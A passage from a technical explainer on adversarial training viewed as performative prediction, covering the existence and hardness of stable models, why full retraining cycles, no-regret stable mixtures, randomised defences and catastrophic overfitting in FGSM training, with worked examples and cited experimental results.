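One experiment used a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated applicants who shift three of their features by ε times the model's weights. Full retraining settled within 20 rounds at every sensitivity tested, from 1 to 100, though with larger swings at the high end. Gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.01 was slower, and it began to oscillate at a sensitivity of 100. This is the reverse of the one-parameter example. Wang and colleagues connect it to the step size, which has to be small relative to how fast the gradient changes. No fixed threshold counts as small enough, so a step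 of 0.01 may be too large.

The robust models were more accurate after deployment than ordinary retraining whenever applicants reacted, and less accurate when they didn't. Wang and colleagues explain part of the gain at high sensitivity by the model pushing applicants into groups that are easier to separate, which has little to do with withstanding attacks. The model is again steering applicants, which is easy when they are simulated and follow a formula.

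### Does a stable model exist?

Retraining can fail to find a stable model even when one exists. At c = 0.5, for example, full retraining diverges from the stable model θ = 1/3. To guarantee that a stable model exists, Perdomo and colleagues require a convex, continuous loss, a finite sensitivity ε of any size, and a closed, bounded and convex set of allowed parameters.

A short argument from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows what matters about the distribution map:

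1. For each θ, let H(θ) be the set of all models with the lowest loss on D(θ). This set is not empty, because a continuous loss has a minimum on a closed and bounded set.
2. H(θ) is convex, because an average of convex losses is convex and its lowest points form a convex set.
3. If D(θ) varies continuously with θ, then H(θ) can't suddenly lose touch with its neighbours. Whenever some models θₖ approach θ and their best replies φₖ approach φ, φ is a best reply to θ.
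4. By Kakutani's theorem, a rule with these properties has some θ that belongs to its own H(θ). That θ is a best reply to the data it induces, so it is stable.

This argument holds for any continuous reaction, whatever the attacker's goal, so proving that a stable model exists doesn't show whether it is good. The argument also gives no method for finding it.

The continuity required in the third step can fail, and then a stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case with the loss (y − θ)², where the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The best reply to any model below ½ is 1, and the best reply to any other model is 0, so no model is its own best reply. Hard-limited attacks can cause the same kind of jump. In the one-parameter example with m = 0.5 and r = 1, the best reply to any positive θ is −0.5 and the best reply to any negative θ is 1.5. Only θ = 0 could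 be stable, depending on how the attacker breaks ties. If the attacker can randomise over tied changes, a stable model exists again, because Kakutani's theorem or its extensions can then be applied to the model and the random attack together.

With a penalty on changes to the inputs, the attacked inputs in this example vary continuously with the model, and the stable model at mc/(c + 1) exists for every positive c. For more curved losses, a small penalty may leave the attacker with several equally good changes, and the attacked inputs can then jump again.

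### Why finding a stable model can be very hard

When ρ is above 1, there is probably no fast general method for finding a stable model, even if we look beyond retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of computational problems that always have a solution but may be very hard to solve. Its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game that isn't zero-sum, and a fast general method for finding stable models would also find these equilibria quickly.

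How far ρ exceeds 1 in the hard cases depends on the accuracy required. If a is the permitted slack, the problem is already hard when ρ is allowed to be as large as 1 + a/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a slack of 0.001. The hard cases look simple, with the quadratic loss ½‖θ − z‖², parameters between 0 and 1, and data that depend on θ through an affine formula (a matrix times θ, plus a constant).

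The construction is simple enough to follow. Take any vector-valued function V for which it is hard to find a θ with V(θ) = 0, and let the model θ induce a single data point at

z = θ − sV(θ)

where s is a small positive number. The gradient of the quadratic loss is θ − z, which equals sV(θ). Away from the edges of the parameter set, θ is therefore stable exactly where V is zero. If V changes by at most L per unit of θ, the data have a sensitivity of at most 1 + sL, and β = γ = 1. Making s smaller brings ρ as close to 1 as desired without changing which models are stable. The price is accuracy, because the gradient shrinks along with s, and a fixed slack would let more and more wrong models pass.

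A second result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. It applies to algorithms that can only propose models and see what full retraining returns for each. For ρ slightly above 1, any such algorithm needs a number of retraining rounds that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

When ρ is at most 1, by contrast, Anagnostides and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works even in cases where ordinary retraining flips between θ and −θ. They also extend it to values of ρ very slightly above 1. The failure at exactly 1 is therefore specific to retraining, but the problem itself becomes hard when ρ is a little larger.

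### How convex attacks escape

The hardness result doesn't carry over to exact attacks with a convex loss, whatever their ρ. Let M again be the worst-case loss and F(θ) the average gradient on the attacked data. If the loss is convex in the parameters for every permitted change, F(θ) is a subgradient of M, so for any two models

M(φ) ≥ M(θ) + F(θ)ᵀ(φ − θ)

M(θ) ≥ M(φ) + F(φ)ᵀ(θ − φ)

Adding these and cancelling M gives

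(F(θ) − F(φ))ᵀ(θ − φ) ≥ 0

A function F with this property is called monotone. Anagnostides and colleagues also rely on monotonicity for their fast method at ρ ≤ 1, where it holds because the reaction is weak. When the attack is exact and the loss is convex, F is monotone without any condition on sensitivity.

The hard cases can't be attacks of this kind. The gradient in the hard cases is Aθ + b, and the proof restricts only the size of the entries of the matrix A. If Aθ + b were the gradient of a convex worst-case loss, A would be symmetric and positive semidefinite. Finding where Aθ + b is zero would then mean minimising a convex quadratic, which is routine.

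More generally, the trainer can minimise M with standard convex methods, which take polynomial time if the attack is fast to compute. For the linear models above, the attack is given by a one-line formula. The resulting model has the lowest worst-case loss, and it is also stable if the attacker breaks ties suitably. The same holds when the attacker is penalised for changing the data, with the net loss in place of M.

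If the loss is γ-strongly convex, so is M, and the left-hand side of the last inequality is at least γ‖θ − φ‖². Gradient descent therefore has the positive k it needs, with k = γ, and the attack's sensitivity no longer reduces it. Sensitivity still affects K, and therefore the step size. In the Euclidean example with r = 0.75, full retraining tripled small errors in the second parameter. Near the same stable model, a gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies those errors by 0.6 and errors in the first parameter by 0.9. At a jump, no finite K exists, so the trainer has to shrink the steps over time.

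The guarantee depends on both assumptions. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, and F may not be monotone when the attacker's goal differs from the trainer's loss. The second assumption can also easily fail in strategic classification. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a variant in which an institution classifies people and also sets what it costs them to change their features, for instance through audits and penalties. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and finding a stable model is again PPAD-hard. Whether the problem is this hard in ordinary strategic classification, where the costs are fixed, is an open question, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier.

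## Why can full retraining after each attack cycle for ever, and what stops it?

Full retraining can cycle forever because a strong enough attack reverses a feature instead of just hiding it. The retrained model relies on the reversed feature, the next attack reverses it again, and the cycle repeats. Taking small gradient steps stops this, as does retraining on the attacked data from every past round instead of only the latest. Gradient steps of suitable size have low regret in the online-learning sense if the loss is convex. Retraining on all past data also has low regret if the loss is strongly convex. If the attack is exact, low regret guarantees that the average worst-case loss of the models from all rounds is close to the lowest possible.

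### A cycle with one parameter

When m = 0.5 and r = 1 in the one-parameter example, the attacker can push every input past zero. The best reply to any positive θ is −0.5, and the best reply to any negative θ is 1.5. Full retraining from θ = 1 therefore goes to −0.5, then to 1.5, and alternates between those two values for ever.

Each of these models classifies its latest training data perfectly but misclassifies every input once the attacker responds. Their worst-case losses are 0.875 and 1.875, while θ = 0 has a worst-case loss of zero. The attacker knows each input's label and uses it to choose how to move the input, so the position of an attacked input reveals its label. A trainer who fits only the latest data therefore learns to predict labels from the latest attack, which doesn't help against the next one.

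Gradient steps of size 0.1 work much better. Starting from 1, θ crosses zero at the eleventh step and then stays between −0.05 and 0.15, where the worst-case loss is below 0.09. With steps of 0.01, θ ends up between −0.005 and 0.015.

What matters is how far the trainer follows each attack before running a new one. Several steps of 0.1 on the same attacked data cover more of the distance to the best model for those data, and θ then swings more widely:

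| Gradient steps per attack | Share of the distance covered | θ eventually stays between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | −0.05 and 0.15 |
| 2 | 19% | −0.10 and 0.29 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.14 and 0.41 |
| 5 | 41% | −0.20 and 0.61 |
| Full retraining | 100% | −0.5 and 1.5 |

### Thousands of features that flip

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that linear classifiers with many features can cycle in the same way. In their game, feature i has an average of μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1, and the features are independent once the label is known. The trainer chooses weights w to minimise the average of

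max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The attacker may change each feature by up to r. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most r, meaning the attacker can move its average to zero or beyond. In each round, the attacker shifts the features by −y · r · sign(w), and the trainer then finds the best weights for the shifted data.

Under these rules, a non-robust feature with a positive weight in one round can't have a positive weight in the next, and the same holds for negative weights. Suppose μᵢ = 0.01, r = 0.02 and the weight is positive. The attack moves the feature's average for label +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The average now has the opposite sign to the label, so the best weight is zero or negative. If it is negative, the next attack moves the average to 0.03, and the best weight is then zero or positive.

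The weights could still settle if they shrank toward zero as they flipped. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one robust feature that is right only with probability p, plus many weak non-robust features. If there are enough weak features, the penalty λ is large enough and r is more than twice each weak feature's average, every retrained model puts at least a fixed share of its squared weight on the weak features, and its total weight stays above a fixed minimum. Since the weak features' weights keep changing sign, successive models stay at least a fixed distance apart. Training keeps using these features because thousands of them together predict the label better than one feature that is often wrong, and the attack changes only the sign of their correlation with the label.

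The game nevertheless has an equilibrium. In it, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full r but each non-robust feature only by μᵢ, which brings that feature's average to zero for both labels. The non-robust feature then contains no useful signal, so its best weight is zero. With that weight, changing the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker loses nothing by stopping at μᵢ. The usual attack instead overshoots μᵢ when the weight is non-zero and leaves the feature alone when the weight is zero, so retraining can make the weight non-zero again.

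Every equilibrium of this game gives non-robust features zero weight. If a non-robust feature had a non-zero weight, setting it to zero would lower the penalty, and it wouldn't raise the average loss on the attacked data, because the attacker can cancel whatever the feature contributes. The trainer could therefore do better, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. The equilibrium model is also unique. If there were two, each would be a best response to the attacks from both equilibria, but with the penalty there is only one best model for any given data.

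Whether a feature counts as "robust" here depends only on its average in each class. Balcan and colleagues point out that a feature is robust if its two class averages are 2.1r apart, even if the attacker can make the two distributions almost coincide. A model that ignores all non-robust features may therefore still have poor robust accuracy.

Balcan and colleagues compared this alternating procedure with direct minimisation, which is possible because the worst attack on a linear model has a simple formula. Inserting the formula into the loss gives

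max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + r‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. They prove that minimising the average of this also gives non-robust features zero weight.

Their synthetic test used 2,000 features and an attack radius of r = 0.02. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the other, weak features had an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The weak features have the same proportions as the one-parameter example, with an attack radius of twice the average. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation reached about 70% on both, the most the robust feature can achieve alone.

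They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, with five gradient steps per round. At an attack radius of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternating training. The weights under alternating training kept changing by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as under direct minimisation. At a radius of 96/255, robust accuracy was around 50% with direct minimisation and 0% with alternating training, and at 128/255 it was zero with both.

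### Why the second step does the damage

Balcan and colleagues then varied the number of gradient steps per round on the MNIST task, at a radius of 64/255. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. One extra step lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20. Direct minimisation improved slightly with more steps.

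The similarity at one step, which the paper calls surprising, follows from Danskin's theorem. The slope of r‖w‖₁ with respect to a non-zero weight is r · sign(w), which is also what the attack adds to the gradient when the trainer holds the attack fixed. A gradient step on freshly attacked data is therefore a gradient step on the direct objective, so with one step per attack the two methods are the same algorithm. With more steps per attack, they differ from the second step onward, because direct minimisation accounts for the attack on the updated weights while the alternating method keeps using the old attack.

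Balcan and colleagues' non-convergence theorem applies to full retraining, because it assumes that the trainer finds the best model for each set of attacked data, although they present it as a result about adversarial training. The standard adversarial training loop computes a new attack before every gradient step, so it is repeated gradient descent, and their experiment suggests that it mostly avoids cycling.

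### Regret and stable mixtures

Online learning offers a general way to describe what full retraining does wrong. In each round t, a learner picks a model θₜ, then sees a loss function ℓₜ and incurs the loss ℓₜ(θₜ). After T rounds, the learner's regret is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ)

Regret(T) is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if Regret(T)/T falls to zero as T grows, whatever the loss functions are, even when an opponent chooses each one after seeing the learner's model θₜ.

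Full retraining fails this test. As it cycles between θ = −0.5 and θ = 1.5, its loss averages 1.375 per round. A trainer who had kept θ = 0.5 throughout would have averaged −0.125 on the same attacked data, so the regret grows by 1.5 per round on average.

Farina and Perdomo, in their paper on online algorithms, connect regret to performative stability. They replace the single stable model with a stable mixture, a random choice among several models. A mixture μ is stable to within a if, for every model φ,

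E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] + a, with θ ∼ μ

A mixture of models is stable to within a if no single model would do better than the mixture by more than a on the data that the mixture's models induce. The theorem is that if a no-regret algorithm produces the models θ₁ to θ_T, an even mixture of all T models is stable to within Regret(T)/T. This holds for any distribution map, even one that jumps or has infinite sensitivity.

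The proof is very short if the learner sees the whole distribution D(θₜ) in each round:

1. Let the loss function in round t be ℓₜ(φ) = DPR(θₜ, φ), the loss of φ on the data that θₜ induces.
2. By the definition of regret, the average of DPR(θₜ, θₜ) over the T rounds is at most the average of DPR(θₜ, φ) plus Regret(T)/T, for every φ.
3. An average over the rounds is an average over the even mixture, so this is already the definition of a stable mixture.

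The data can depend on the model because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees θₜ before choosing the data. If the learner sees only one example zₜ from D(θₜ) per round, the proof must also account for sampling error. The algorithm fixes θₜ before drawing zₜ, so the error in each round averages zero whatever happened earlier, and the theorem holds on average over the samples.

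How quickly a mixture becomes stable depends on the algorithm. Below, G is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, W is the greatest distance between two allowed models, and γ measures strong convexity as before.

| Procedure | Loss | Stable to within, after T rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient steps of W/(G√t) | Convex | 1.5GW/√T |
| Gradient steps of 1/(γt) | γ-strongly convex | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
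| Retraining on all past data | γ-strongly convex | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
| An online version of Newton's method | Squared or log loss, d parameters | Proportional to d · ln T/T |

If G, W and γ are all 1, the first bound gives 22,500 rounds to reach a = 0.01, and the second and third give about 340.

These guarantees hold without the contraction theorem's condition on ρ. They are consistent with the PPAD-hardness result because that result is about finding a single stable model.

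### Retraining on every past attack

The third row of the table describes a small change to full retraining that stops the cycle. The trainer keeps the old attacked data instead of discarding it, and fits each new model to everything collected so far. Farina and Perdomo call this "retraining", and in online learning it is known as "follow the leader".

In the one-parameter example, the best model for any collection of attacked data is the average of yx′ over that collection. With m = 0.5 and r = 1, starting from θ = 1:

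| Round | θ | Attacked inputs | Average of yx′ so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5y | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5y | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5y | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.5y | 0 |

The fifth model is θ = 0, which has the lowest worst-case loss. The later models depend on how the attacker breaks ties. If the attacker leaves the inputs alone when θ = 0, the sixth model is 0.1, the seventh is 0, the eighth is 0.07 and the ninth is 0. The model keeps moving away from zero and back, but by less each time.

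When the model is retrained on all past attacks, the latest attack makes up only 1/t of the data in round t, so it can move the model only 1/t as far as full retraining would. In this example, retraining this way is exactly the same as taking gradient steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These steps shrink in the way gradient descent needs to converge when the attack jumps.

The same change helps even when no single stable model exists. In the example Farina and Perdomo revisit, the outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise, so full retraining under squared loss alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes instead gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, which approaches ½. Here ½ is also the performatively optimal model, but in general a stable mixture need not be optimal.

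The drawback is that each round adds more data to store and fit. After 100 rounds, the trainer is fitting a model to 100 altered copies of the dataset. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has a guarantee of the same form and needs to store only the current model.

### What a stable mixture implies for robustness

If the attack is exact, the argument that made a single stable model robust also works for mixtures. Let the mixture μ be stable to within a, and let M again be the worst-case loss. For every model φ,

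E[M(θ)] = E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] + a ≤ M(φ) + a, with θ ∼ μ

The average worst-case loss of the models in the mixture is therefore at most *a* above the minimum that any single model can achieve. At least one of them does as well as this average. The chance of drawing a model whose worst-case loss is more than 10*a* above the minimum is at most one in ten.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the trainer doesn't need to draw a model at all. M is then convex too, so the model with the averaged parameters, θ̄, satisfies

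M(θ̄) ≤ E[M(θ)] ≤ M(φ) + a

In the one-parameter example, retraining on all past attacks gives an average worst-case loss of 0.25 over the first 10 models and 0.028 over the first 100. After 100 rounds, the averaged parameter is θ̄ ≈ 0.02, which has a worst-case loss of about 0.01.

The guarantee for averaging comes from low regret, which full retraining lacks, so averaging alone is not enough. The two models in the full-retraining cycle average to 0.5, and the worst-case loss of that average stays at 0.375 however long the cycle runs.

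The averaged model can also be robust without being anywhere near stable. At θ̄ ≈ 0.02, the attacker moves the inputs to −0.5y, and full retraining would jump straight to −0.5. In their paper on model deployments, Farina and Perdomo show when averaging does give a stable model. They require ρ to be at most 1, and the mixture has to meet a slightly stronger condition than stability:

E[F(θ)ᵀ(θ − φ)] ≤ a for every φ, with θ ∼ μ

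where F(θ) is the average gradient on the data that θ induces. The hard-limited attack violates the condition on ρ because it jumps at zero.

The same paper proves that stable mixtures exist for every distribution map if the loss is convex and the set of allowed models is closed, bounded and convex. The proof treats the search as a zero-sum game. One player picks the mixture μ, the other picks a rival model φ, and the rival's score is E[DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, φ)]. If the rival moves first, the other player can answer with a mixture containing only φ, which makes the score zero. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter here, so for any positive number, however small, some mixture keeps every rival's score below it.

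Sometimes mixtures can be as close to stable as desired, but none is exactly stable. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the data depend only on the sign of θ. An even mixture of a and −a is stable to within a for every positive a, but no mixture is exactly stable. The same is true of the one-parameter example if the attacker leaves the inputs unaltered at θ = 0. A mixture that uses 0.01 three times out of four and −0.01 otherwise is stable to within 0.008, and moving both values toward zero brings this bound as close to zero as desired. Always using θ = 0 is stable only to within 0.125, because retraining on the unaltered inputs would lower the loss by that much.

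Convexity is essential. For the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo find a case where, for every mixture, some single model does better by at least ¼. This happens when the data are at z = θ, where an exact attacker would put them because the loss there reaches its maximum of 1. All models are then equally robust, since they have the same worst-case loss, but no mixture of them is even roughly stable.

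In that paper, Farina and Perdomo mainly aim to reduce the number of deployments. Gradient descent takes a number of rounds that grows like a power of 1/a, so they replace it with a method that repeatedly cuts the set of possible models in two and takes only about d · log(1/a) rounds for d parameters. This helps a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. But an adversarial trainer can attack as many models as computing time allows, and usually has a large d. At a = 0.01 with 10,000 parameters, d · ln(1/a) is about 46,000, so even ignoring constants, the new method may take more rounds than the 22,500 calculated above for gradient descent.

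### Attacks on the drawn model and attacks on the mixture

In Farina and Perdomo's setting, people respond to the model that the learner has actually drawn, so a stable mixture in their sense is not a randomised defence. In their example, an education department draws a model to predict which students will graduate, and each student reacts to that model's prediction. The equivalent attacker sees which model was drawn before choosing a change, so the relevant loss is E[M(θ)]. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it averages, so randomising never beats the best single model against this attacker.

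Other work assumes an attacker who knows the models and their probabilities but not which one will handle the input. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls this an oblivious adversary. Meunier and colleagues define the worst-case loss of a mixture against it as

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of E[ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)] ], with (x, y) ∼ D₀ and θ ∼ μ

The attacker must now choose one change δ to use against all the models. A shared change can't do more damage than a separate change for each model, so the loss is at most E[M(θ)]. A random choice of model is therefore never less robust than the worst model in the set. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves this bound for classification error, and also constructs two classifiers for which averaging the *outputs* gives a model less robust than either.

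In Meunier and colleagues' example with points on a line, an even mixture of the two classifiers has a worst-case error of ¾ if the attacker can't see which classifier is drawn, but 1, the same as either classifier alone, if the attacker can. The theorem on stable mixtures can't help against an attacker who sees the draw, because no method of choosing between the two classifiers has low regret. The chosen classifier makes an error on every attacked input, while the other would make an error on at most half. Over many rounds, whichever classifier the trainer used less often would have had an average error of at most ¾ on the same inputs, compared with the trainer's 1, so the regret averages at least ¼ per round.

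If the attacker can't see the draw, gradient descent works again, provided that the trainer treats the *probability* as the parameter. Let q be the probability of using the first classifier. The worst-case error is then

½ + ½ · max(q, 1 − q)

which is convex in q and lowest at q = ½. Full retraining would jump between q = 0 and q = 1, always switching to the classifier that the last attack didn't target, whereas small gradient steps settle near ½. Meunier and colleagues prove a general version for any fixed collection of classifiers, including neural networks. The mixture's worst-case loss is always convex in the probabilities, so repeatedly attacking the mixture and taking a gradient step on the probabilities brings the best mixture so far close to the optimum, as long as the attack is nearly exact.

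When the loss is convex in the parameters themselves, a single model with the averaged parameters θ̄ is at least as robust as the mixture, even against an attacker who can't see which model is drawn. This is because, for any attacked input, the loss of θ̄ is no higher than the average loss of the models. Meunier and colleagues likewise prove that the order of play doesn't matter for single classifiers when the loss and the set of parameters are convex. They add that this result has limited use, because earlier work shows that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

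### Does randomising help in practice?

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes another game in which retraining can cycle. The attacker can move each input only a limited distance, and it also incurs a small penalty, either for every input it moves or for the distance it moves them. It therefore attacks only where the attack will change the prediction. The attacker moves positive examples out of the strip just on the positive side of the decision boundary. This leaves mostly negative examples there, so the best retrained classifier relabels the strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium between a single classifier and a single attack, so no single classifier is stable. The game of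 Balcan and colleagues has an equilibrium because its attacker incurs no penalty and can make changes that affect no prediction.

Pinot and colleagues address this by mixing two consecutive models from the cycle. They take any classifier, find the best attack on it, train a second classifier on the attacked data, and choose between the two at random, with most of the probability on the first. They prove that, for a certain range of probabilities, this mixture does strictly better than the first classifier alone against an attacker who can't see which classifier was drawn. In one small illustration, the attacker can fool a standard classifier on eight points, an adversarially trained one on seven, and an even mixture on an average of 6.5.

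They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. Accuracy under a PGD attack on the mixture was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40%.

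Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on CIFAR-10. They trained up to four networks together, always on attacks against the current mixture, and adjusted the mixture's probabilities during training. Robust accuracy was just over one percentage point higher than with standard adversarial training, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Both papers used the same attack radius, but Meunier and colleagues used a stronger attack, with five restarts and two loss functions. The networks and training also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But defences have often looked weaker under better attacks, so the 13-point gain may be overstated.

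Randomising also protects less well against an attacker who can try more than once. If an attack succeeds half the time, at least one of five independent tries will succeed about 97% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 for randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. The defence's robust accuracy fell as the number of tries rose, while a version with no randomness at prediction time kept the same robust accuracy.

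## What changes with neural networks and imperfect attacks?

With neural networks, the attack algorithm determines the distribution map, and it may miss the most damaging change. A network can then be almost stable on the data it induces and still have no robustness. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, a well-documented failure. Another failure, robust overfitting, can occur even under a strong attack, because stability on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. Some theorems cover non-convex losses, but their guarantees are weaker than in the convex case, and attacks on networks generally violate their assumptions.

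### The attack defines the map

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the best attack on a neural network is NP-hard. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 2³⁰⁷² ways to move them all up or down by r. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) chooses one of these using the gradient at a single point. This choice is exactly right if the gradient is the same everywhere in the permitted set, as it is for a linear model. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can account for curvature in the loss, but it takes longer. Ten-step PGD needs eleven gradient computations for every update of the network, compared with two for FGSM.

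Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a way to measure how well an attack has done its job. If g is the gradient of the loss at the altered input x′, the measure is

c(x′) = r‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)ᵀg

The value c is how much further the loss could rise within the permitted set if it were linear around x′. If the loss were concave in the input, c would be an upper bound on how much the attack had missed. But a network's loss isn't concave, and c can also be near zero because the gradient is, so a low c doesn't prove that the attack was strong. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, lower values of c late in training were associated with better robustness. Early in training, strong attacks were unnecessary and perhaps harmful, since replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training set) improved the final network.

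### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out to show that FGSM was good enough to use throughout training. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, varying the attack's starting point and step size, and tested each one with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
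| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's change | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The best FGSM run took 12 minutes and the PGD run 69, so the random start looked like a bargain. But two of the runs ended with no robustness whatever. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to zero *on the training data*, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense of doing well on training examples and badly on new ones. The network has overfitted to the attack. (The run that starts from the previous batch's change has a memory, so it isn't strictly repeated gradient descent on a distribution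 map.)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used test images to track a similar run of FGSM training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, the attack made images easier for one FGSM-trained network to classify. At the end of training, the network classified 94.2% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly, but only 75.4% of unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can carry information about the label, and the network seems to have learned to use that information. Full retraining also exploited label information in the attack when it cycled in the one-parameter example.

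### Nearly stable and not at all robust

By the earlier bound, a model's worst-case loss is within a + b of the minimum. Here a is the largest reduction in loss that any other model could achieve on the data this model induces, and b is the loss that the attack misses. We can roughly estimate both from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's figures if we take the error rate as the loss and the test images as the base data.

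After the collapse, the network gets 13.3% of its own FGSM-attacked images wrong. Another model could lower the error on those images by at most 13.3 percentage points, so a is at most 0.133. The network's error rate under PGD is 100%, so b is 0.867. Before the collapse, the error rate was 56.5% under FGSM and 59.9% under PGD. At that point, a could have been as high as 0.565, and b was at least 0.034, or higher if PGD missed any successful attacks.

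So the collapsed network is close to stable under the FGSM map, and its performative risk there is less than a quarter of what it was before. By the training loop's standard, nothing has gone wrong. The bound still holds, but a + b can be as large as 1, in which case the bound allows any error rate. In the same study, networks trained with ten-step PGD kept about 50% accuracy under strong PGD.

Adversarial training is also still identical to repeated gradient descent, because this identity doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. However, stability no longer implies robustness.

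### Why it happens and what prevents it

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM without a random start fails because the network never trains on changes smaller than r. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel value by exactly r, as FGSM does. The resulting network was as robust as one from ordinary PGD training (50.6% against 50.5%), which is evidence against that explanation. They found that a random start helps mostly by making the average change smaller. FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start, when both were stopped early. The random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again.

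Their own explanation is that the network stops being locally linear. They compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse, so a single gradient then gave little information about the rest of the permitted set. In a tiny network with four filters, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero restored most of the alignment. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients. It prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

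Many other remedies followed. *SORA* (2026) sorts them by strategy, including random noise, regularization and attack steps whose size adapts during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm that limits the single-step attack, which takes about 2% more computation than FGSM. This method reaches 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when combined with a noisy start and a term that rewards consistent outputs. Researchers agree less about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern that triggers a chosen output, and calls both "trigger overfitting". This explanation is consistent with the network that did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

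Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse by saving the network and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but after the collapse the same path removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

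I̶n̶ that argument, the measured loss is the performative risk under the FGSM map, because the attack changes along the path.

The training step instead holds the attack fixed, and with a weak attack its gradient can differ from the slope of the performative risk. Under the proportional attack in the one-parameter example, the performative risk is flat at θ = 0.5, yet training moves on to 0.667. Training may therefore still move the model along Pan's path even if the loss there is flat. A better test would be to freeze the attack at one end of the path and measure the loss again.

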